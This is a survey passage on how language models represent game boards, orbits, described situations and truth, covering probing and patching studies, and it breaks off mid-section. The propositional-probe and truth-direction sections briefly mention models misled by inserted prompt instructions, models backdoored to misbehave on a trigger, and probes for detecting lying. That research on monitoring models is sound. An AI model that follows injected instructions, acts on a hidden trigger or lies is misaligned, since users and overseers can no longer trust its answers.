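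The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, implies that some continuation distinguishes any two distinct states of such a system. The shortest one may be very long, in which case a test of single moves will miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole system if its next-token predictions are exactly right after every possible sequence, but there is no similar guarantee for predictions that are almost always right.

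On the same measures, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored well, and it completed nearly perfect games after forced detours. The version trained on tournament games scored poorly and failed as soon as its games were diverted. Random play covers many positions that good players avoid, which may force a model to learn rules that hold everywhere. Human writing is probably more like tournament play, since people write only a small, purposeful selection of possible sentences. The Manhattan routes are still used as a test. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses them to look for broken routes that next-step prediction alone tends to hide.

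### Orbits without gravity

A world model should also help with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

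The researchers then trained the model further on examples of gravitational force. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A model that already represented masses and distances should have learned this easily, but its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different formula for the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't include distance. When a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times. The examples therefore contained enough information, although the simple predictor had an easier task because it didn't have to extract masses from a list of positions.

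A model can predict orbits well without a concept of force. Planets follow smooth, repeating paths, and Kepler described the shapes of those paths accurately before Newton explained them. Training rewarded the transformer only for predicting positions.

For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels and measured two tendencies on new examples:

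respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

On both rescaled measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A network with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so earlier training on the game gave no advantage here.

This need not contradict the experiments on Othello-GPT, because random labels test which properties a model relies on when it has few examples, and a network may represent the board without relying on it. Other results in the same study support this reading. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, a transformer pretrained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. The pretrained transformer was also worse at telling two boards apart when the same moves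 were legal on both (0.46, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed). Training seems to have made it rely more on the parts of the board that matter for the next move.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

General-purpose models can show similar gaps. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The model solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible (a compression score of 21%).

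The 2025 study included a small test of three newer reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most predictions were poor, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Newton's law appears many times in these models' training text, so the test mainly shows that they did not recognise that it applied.

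In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how shortcuts inside a general-purpose model can combine to produce a correct answer. They gave prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to two sizes of Llama 3 and to the older models Pythia and GPT-J, all of which had to answer without written working. Patching experiments on the smaller Llama 3 suggested that the MLPs in the middle and late layers compute the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to produce correct answers.

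Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. No single rule can identify 158, but when several each raise its score a little, it gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

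This "bag of heuristics" differs from both a memorised table of answers and the method of subtraction that children learn, and it is not guaranteed to work for every pair of numbers. The model made mistakes when its rules together gave the correct answer too little support, not because it lacked relevant rules. These models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes a digit-by-digit method harder to learn, so the findings might not apply to models that read one digit at a time.

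But a model that relies on heuristics can still have representations. The model uses the size of a result and whether a number is even, which are real properties of the numbers. Other researchers have also described Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics, although interventions on its board representation change its moves as predicted. A network could compute a usable board representation from many narrow rules, but it would be reliable only for positions those rules covered.

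### Facts in reverse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models that learn a fact in one order can recall it in the other. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on statements about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a work called "A Journey Through Time". When the training statements put the description first, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the statements put the name first, the model never gave the right name from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

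GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry for real people. Berglund and colleagues found that it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. GPT-4 may also have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama models without such training had the same difficulty.

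The reversal curse affects parametric knowledge, the facts a model recalls from training. The same models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. If a model reads in a letter that R is allergic to penicillin, it can say who in the letter has the allergy, even if it could not have recalled the fact in that direction from training. The reversal curse therefore shows that a model does not store a fact from training as a record it can look up from either end, but it is not evidence that models fail to represent the sentences they read. By Budding's standard for tacit knowledge, a model with the reversal curse has no single component responsible for answering every question about that fact.

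The reversal curse also depends on how developers train the model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM and 0% for Llama, which has a different training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and found far better performance on reversed facts. These results are early, and the question was still open in 2026, when another study, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined it.

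### Familiar problems with small changes

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school mathematics, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names, numbers and known correct answers. The reasoning steps stayed the same, so a model that had understood the original problem should have solved the variants too.

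Across the 50 sets, the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Much of this variation could be chance, though Mirzadeh and colleagues took it as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model had a 0.8 probability of solving each problem, whatever the names and numbers, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 sets would then typically be about 18 points apart. Differences in difficulty between the problems would narrow this gap, but 12 or 15 points would not be surprising.

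For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the distribution of scores on altered versions, which suggests that some of the original problems had leaked into training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. But the overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.

The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to the math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 both subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and substantially even for o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time.

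These scores describe models from 2024 and are not a reliable guide to current ones. Higher scores from a later model would not show whether it had learned structure or shortcuts, because Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and similar problems may since have entered training data. A fair test of a new model needs alterations its developers could not have anticipated.

Even for the 2024 models, the wrong answer has several possible explanations. A model might not represent that a small kiwi is still a kiwi. It might represent this but give more weight to a habit from school problems, where nearly every number matters. Or it might infer that the person who mentioned the small kiwis wanted to leave them out. All three would produce 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that showing models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant remark, did not help some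 models but greatly improved others. The models that improved could evidently solve such problems, although their earlier answers gave little sign of it.

Altered problems can therefore reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, but they are poor evidence of what else it represents. To find that out, an experimenter would have to probe and alter the model's activations, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board. If a probe could read from the activations that the five small kiwis still belong to Oliver's total, and strengthening that signal changed the answer to 190, then the model had the information but failed to use it. Unlike Othello, ordinary language has no rules from which a program could compute every state, but experimenters can write short passages in which they know where each object is.

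## How models represent a described situation

Kim and Schuster (2023) devised a task in which ordinary sentences describe a small world whose state the experimenter can always work out. The text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to twelve operations that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them between boxes. For example, Box 0 holds a hat, Box 1 a peach and Box 2 a jar. Someone then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the hat from Box 0 to Box 1. The model must complete the sentence "Box 1 contains the", and the right answer is the peach, the watch and the hat.

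A model can answer some of these questions by copying from the opening description, because no operation affected the box in question. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore separates these cases from the rest. It also compares models with a program that guesses up to three of the objects mentioned together with the box.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes an earlier attempt to read changing situations from activations. Researchers used probes to identify how much liquid each of several beakers held, and its colour, after a series of instructions. To find a beaker's final state, they probed the activations at the words that had described its initial state. This could work because the models, BART and T5, read the passage in both directions, so activations at early words can reflect later events.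 Most current models read only from left to right, so later text cannot alter the activations at words such as "the peach is in Box 1", and the model has to register any change somewhere else.

### Linking an object to its box

Before a model can track changes in a described situation, it must link each entity to its attributes, which is called binding. Without binding, its activations could represent a peach, a jar, Box 1 and Box 2, but not which object is in which box.

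Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with sentences about people and countries. Suppose Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches one label to both "Alice" and "France" and a different label to both "Bob" and "Thailand". They call these labels binding IDs. To say where Bob lives, the model finds the country with the same binding ID as Bob and answers "Bangkok". The IDs don't depend on the names or countries, so the first pair in any passage gets the same one. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, the model just adds the ID to the rest of the representation:

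activation at country a in pair k = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the binding ID. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two IDs by averaging activations over many passages, so that the countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", which should exchange the two IDs and leave the countries unchanged. In LLaMA 30B, accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Exchanging the IDs of the two names had the same effect. When they exchanged both, the IDs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. If the first exchange had only damaged the activations, a second would not have restored accuracy. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

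The IDs are also partly reusable across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt took a version of the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, and replaced its IDs with IDs estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with IDs estimated from the capitals task itself, 71% with IDs from questions about coloured shapes, and 47% with IDs from short biographies. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) connects binding more directly to order of mention. It identifies a small part of activation space that encodes whether an entity came first, second or third, and changing this part changes which attribute the model retrieves.

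### Pointers, and what characters believe

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses these order labels to reach an answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. They describe the following steps in Llama 3 70B:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which encodes whether it was the first or second of its kind.
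2. At the word "coffee", the model gathers copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup. These serve as an address, and the ID for the drink sits beside them.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs travel to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's ID, "second drink".
4. This ID then serves as a pointer itself, and attention uses it to retrieve the word "coffee".

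Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. They tested it with interchange interventions, which patch activations between two texts chosen so that each hypothesis predicts a different answer. Their second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activation at its last token into the run on the original story. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the activation already held the word. But when they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was not the right answer to either question. A model that passed the drink itself to the last token could not have given this answer. At that stage the activation carried only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

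The characters in these stories cannot see each other's actions unless the text says so. The correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is therefore "unknown", but it becomes "coffee" if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which one character could observe the other into one in which he could not. In layers 10 to 23, copying the activations for the sentence about who can see whom was enough to change the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. After layer 31, copying those for the question and answer tokens was enough. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they copied both sets. A lookback would produce this pattern, because copying only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched. It is less certain what the model retrieves in this step, though the results are consistent with it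 retrieving the observed character's ordering ID.

All these experiments used only stories whose questions the model answered correctly, and most used 80 stories. They show in detail how the model succeeds with two characters and two containers, but not how often it relies on the same mechanism elsewhere.

### Longer lists

Order labels work less well when a text mentions many pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models then combine position with two other kinds of information. They separated the three with another interchange intervention. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text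 into the run on the original:

| Mechanism | What the copied activation points to | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pie |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who loves tea?". "Tim" comes before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" cannot contain any information about tea for the model to search for. To check that the copied activation held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original. The patched model did not output "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word.

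With 20 groups of entities, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups p, l and r respectively, and each w is a learned weight. A bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour a single group. N is a bell curve centred on p, and it is wider when p is near the middle of the list. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability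 (0.50). This comparison puts position at a slight disadvantage, because it assumes that position picks out exactly one group. With the bell curve but without the other two mechanisms, the score was between 0.69 and 0.84.

The researchers also inserted filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. This suggests that a model reading a long list of a patient's medicines might mistakenly match a drug with the dose of another drug listed nearby.

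### Reading statements from activations

An observer can also use binding to read whole statements from a model. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced propositional probes to do this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (ICLR 2025). Some of the probes identify what a token's activation represents, such as a person or an occupation. The method then compares activations within the part of activation space that carries binding and pairs each person with the best match. From a text about Maria, a nurse, and Tom, a baker, it would produce WorksAs(Maria, nurse) and WorksAs(Tom, baker), logical forms like those in the clinic record.

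Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The most important result for reliability is that the probes were more faithful to the text than the model's answers were in three situations. These were when an instruction inserted in the prompt misled the model, when the researchers had trained the model to misbehave in response to a trigger, and when gender stereotypes about occupations influenced the answer. The model had evidently represented the text better than it answered, so an observer with the probes could have noticed the mistake.

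The probes can find only statements built from a fixed list of relations and values. The texts also described facts that did not change, so the results do not show that an observer could read off the contents of a box after several operations.

### When the situation changes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model updates the contents of all the boxes as it reads, or works out the contents of one box when it reaches the question. The study uses the box task with its operations, mainly in CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B.

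The researchers trained linear probes on the activation at the last word of "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. Most objects never appear in a given text, so a probe could score well by always answering "none". The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on only the objects that the text mentioned. In CodeLlama, this accuracy stayed below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. Probes that only detected whether an object was in the box named in the phrase reached nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5. Other probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned. At the last word, the model therefore had information about many objects but had not organised it by box. Llama showed the same pattern.

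By that point the model needs the contents of only one box, so it might have stored the contents of the others in activations at earlier words. Tang and colleagues tested this by probing the box number in each operation for that box's current contents. The probes' 88% accuracy on mentioned objects in CodeLlama is misleading because most of those objects were in other boxes. The probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. At the last word of the question, these figures were 63% and 57%. A box's contents are therefore much easier to read once the question has named it, though the probes still make many errors.

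Tang and colleagues also concluded that the model combines the relevant operations in parallel, rather than working through them one by one from layer to layer. If it worked through them in sequence, probes for a box's earlier contents should have done best in earlier layers, and probes for its final contents in later ones, but the researchers found no such pattern.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the probing results. First, a linear probe can miss information that is present, as initially happened with Othello-GPT. Second, Tang and colleagues probed the models without giving them worked examples, and the models did the task badly in that form. When one operation had affected the box, CodeLlama listed its exact contents only 12.6% of the time, even with empty boxes excluded. Llama scored 28.8% with empty boxes included, but 91.3% when the prompt contained two worked examples.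 A model that does the task well might do it differently. The second objection applies less to the analysis of layers, which used only examples that the models answered correctly.

### Adding and removing objects

The model processes an operation that puts an object into a box much as it processes the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced both through the model's attention heads, the units within a layer that each direct attention separately. Some heads link the object to the box number. Others carry the object's position to the last token, where a final group uses it to retrieve the object. The description and the operation use mostly different heads to link the object to the box, but one group can perform the same function as the other. Both use the same part of activation space to pass on the position.

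The model handles removal differently. When Tang and colleagues added an instruction to remove an object, that object fell in the model's ranking of possible answers relative to the other objects. It also fell, though less, when the question was about a different box. Probes detected a removal tag at two places in the instruction, the object and the box number. Erasing the tag at the object, in the early layers, made the model name the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The tag that the model uses therefore marks the object as gone from every box, not just from the one named in the instruction. This never causes a mistake in the original task, because each object occurs in only one box.

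Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict errors that the original task could not reveal. They wrote 300 examples for each of three cases and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Case | Example | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Same object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
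| Removal, then return | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The case with two pills is the best evidence because it leaves no doubt about what the writer wants. When an instruction names the wrong box, a reader might reasonably assume that the writer made a slip and wants the hat gone. For the returned peach, the prediction held for CodeLlama but not for Llama, which must have some way of letting the later operation override the earlier one. Erasing the tag corrected 73% of CodeLlama's errors with the pills but only 24% of those with the peach. Tang and colleagues suggest that in the peach case the model has to put the operations in the right order, which erasing a tag cannot do.

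### Swapping two boxes

About a month after that study appeared, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested a different operation, swapping, in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their example, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the question is what R contains. They tested four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

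The model had represented something about the swap before the question, but not the complete new arrangement. If the activation at the full stop after the sentence about the swap contained the complete arrangement, replacing it with one from a text with a different arrangement should change the answers about all the boxes. The replacement had a limited effect, and only for the box that the original question was about. Replacing the activation at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, and for every box.

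Oh and Demberg propose that the model starts with the binding ID of Box R, uses the swap to replace it with the ID of Box S, and then retrieves the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to give the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. The researchers also changed the binding ID that some of these heads search for, and in 47% of cases the heads' attention moved to the other pair. When they made the same change to the IDs at the positions being searched, the effect mostly disappeared, as expected if the heads match IDs. In the Llama models, this matching was less clear, and most of the effect came from the IDs at the searched positions.

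In both studies, models do most of the computation when they reach the question, but they register operations earlier. Tang and colleagues' removal tags are also present before the question. However, the removal tag does not depend on the box, while the information about a swap is tied to particular boxes. This difference may simply reflect the operations themselves, since a model can handle most removals by suppressing the object everywhere but has no equivalent shortcut for a swap. Oh and Demberg found the same pattern with more boxes and with an additional, irrelevant swap, though they did not test removal or several swaps that affect the same box.

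### Parts and links without a running record

The models in these experiments meet some of the requirements for an explicit meaning representation. They represent objects and boxes separately and link them with labels. Experimenters can change a link and predict the model's new answer. The models also reuse these parts across different names, objects and, to some extent, tasks. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the models only complete patterns.

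But the models do not seem to revise their earlier representations. When the hat moves to Box 1, its original link to Box 0 remains. The model encodes the move at a later point in the text and computes the contents of Box 1 only when something depends on them. A truth maintenance system would have updated its record immediately. Othello-GPT also tracked the whole board, perhaps because any tile can affect which moves are legal next, whereas the next word of a story rarely depends on the contents of all seven boxes.

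If an observer asked one of these models about each box in turn halfway through a text, the model would work out each answer separately, and the answers might be inconsistent. For example, it might leave the hat out of Box 3 without placing it in any other box. An observer who inspects the model at that point should therefore not expect to find a current list of where each object is. These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, answering without written reasoning. A model that writes down the contents of every box after each operation has a running record in its own text.

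The activations could correctly link patient R to both her reported allergy and her negative skin test. The treatment plan would still depend on how the model combines the two when writing it. If the model handles the negative test the way these models handle removal, it may also ignore the penicillin allergy of another patient in the same document.

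## How models represent whether a statement is true

A model can link patient R to a penicillin allergy whether or not she has one, so an observer would also need a signal for truth to catch a false claim. Researchers have mostly looked for a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They usually test it on common knowledge, such as which country a city is in, because a model can judge such statements from what it learned in training.

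### Finding the direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used templates to build lists of simple statements, each mixing true and false ones. One list had sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", while others translated Spanish words or compared two numbers. The researchers first used patching to find where in the text LLaMA-2-13B encodes whether a statement is true. Their prompt gave two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced single activations with those from a run that had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", and measured how far each replacement shifted probability from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

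Three groups of activations had a large effect. Those at the city's name probably encode the city, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer. The third group is at the statement's last word and full stop, so Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction there.

To find one, the experimenter runs a whole list through the model, saves the activation at each full stop and subtracts the overall average. The simplest method takes the mean activation for the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the mean for the false ones, μ⁻:

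θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(true) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the centred activation for a new statement. If it lies on the same side as the true statements, θ·x is positive and the probability is above one half. Logistic regression uses the same formula but replaces θ with a learned direction w, which it adjusts to fit the probabilities to the labels. This can pull w away from the direction that encodes truth. For example, if the cities also differ in fame and the direction for fame overlaps with the one for truth, logistic regression tilts w to compensate. The tilt helps to sort the statements but may make w a worse direction for steering. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods sorted statements about equally well and that the mean difference had more influence on the model's output. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that logistic regression was among the most accurate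 methods it compared and that the mean difference did reasonably well, with accuracy highest in the middle layers.

A probe trained on cities may have learned something specific to cities, so the next step is to test it on another topic. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how well a classifier could do on such a test from wording alone, without a language model. When the researchers trained such a classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, it scored 0.49, about chance. Marks and Tegmark's published probes scored 0.97 on the same test for both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, so shared wording can't explain their result.

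Transfer from "x is larger than y" to "x is smaller than y" was much worse. The wording classifier scored 0.00, because any pair of numbers that makes one sentence true makes the other false. The probe scored 0.07 for the 13B model and 0.55 for the 70B model. A probe trained on a single template can therefore misclassify almost every statement in a closely related one.

The last step is to steer the model by shifting its activations along the direction. Marks and Tegmark report that this made LLaMA-2 treat false statements as true and vice versa, so the model uses at least some of the information that the probe detects.

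### Negation and belief

An earlier method did without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out once with "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first version and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. It then trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

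[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. Setting both to 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term pushes one of them towards zero. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Across five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the false examples changed the model's answers without removing the information behind the right ones. But the false examples didn't mislead most of the models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

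The formula only requires a property that one version of each pair has and the other lacks, so many properties other than truth would satisfy it, such as being what most people would say. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly objects that after CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the next most prominent one may not be the model's knowledge.

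Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a non-linear classifier on statements labelled true or false, and concluded that a model's internal state shows when it is lying. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not". According to Marks and Tegmark, the CCS probes had similar problems. One explanation is that a probe trained only on statements without "not" learns whether two words belong together. Such a probe would classify "Paris is not in France" as true because "Paris" and "France" belong together.

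A probe trained to detect truth could also be detecting how probable the model finds the text. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, but for the negated versions the correlation was −0.63. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on both kinds of statement together, so that neither word association nor probability could reliably predict truth across the training data.

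Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested how truth probes handle negation across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for plain statements about which country a city is in were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, these probes were almost always wrong on negated statements, but by the middle layers they worked on both kinds. The early layers seem to represent whether the city and country match, and later layers seem to take account of "not". A researcher who probes only one layer could therefore conclude that the model has a general truth direction or that it has none, depending on the layer.

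The same study found that truth directions work best for facts a model can recall. For arithmetic, and for statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country, the direction appeared in later layers. Probes also transferred less well as statements required more steps. This matters for a treatment plan, because to judge whether "R can safely take amoxicillin" is true, the model has to combine R's allergy with the fact that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, rather than recall a single fact.

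Levinstein and Herrmann also doubted on conceptual grounds that such probes identify beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on nearly every theory, belief involves dispositions to act. A direction that perfectly separated true statements from false ones would therefore not count as a belief if it had no effect on what the model went on to say or infer. Evidence of belief would have to include interventions, or tests of whether the model maintains a claim and reasons from it.

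### Why training might produce a truth direction

Nobody labels sentences as true or false when training a model to predict text, so a truth direction needs explaining. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one forms because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to go on to write that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first statement as false can better predict the second.

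Evidence that this happens in real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as certainly not having happened in 0.09% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. This evidence is rather indirect, because an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would add to the figure even though it contains no false statement.

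The more convincing part of the study is a small artificial language. Each text has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that can't tell which kind of text it is reading should give the correct second attribute a probability of

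ρ + (1 − ρ) / |A|

where |A| is the number of possible attributes. A model that can tell should give it a probability of 1 in a true text and 1/|A| in a false one. When there are many attributes, the gain from knowing which kind of text it is approaches −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits. That is one bit when half the texts are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

When 99% of the training texts were true, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. At that stage, it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first one. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model started to become less confident in the memorised answer after a falsehood.

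Ravfogel and colleagues also explained how the network computes this signal. Attention adds together what the subject and the attribute contribute. If the attribute is the one the model memorised for that subject, the two contributions largely cancel and leave a short vector; otherwise they don't. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which magnifies what is left in the true case and makes the next prediction more confident. Without this rescaling, no linear probe could separate the two cases.

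Ravfogel and colleagues tested two predictions on Llama 3 8B. The probability of correctly answering a question about someone's language was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding three times the mean difference between true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Both results fit the theory, but they don't show that a large model computes truth the way the small one does. The researchers present their mechanism as only one possibility.

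In the artificial language, "true" means the attribute that most often accompanies a subject in training, so a common misconception would count as true. The theory also implies that the signal is useful because it helps the model predict how the current text will continue. If so, we should expect the signal to depend on the context, especially in a conversation where one speaker has started to make strange claims.

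### A direction that flips during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such an effect in January 2026, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half. Some were generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, which should have the same answer in any conversation. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks whether the model has subjective experiences.

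The researchers gave the model each question with both possible answers and saved the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a logistic regression on generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, then summarised its performance on other questions with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted into a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual answer. If the probe gives the factual answer 3 and the non-factual answer −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative total means that, on average, the non-factual answers lie further towards the "factual" end than the factual ones.

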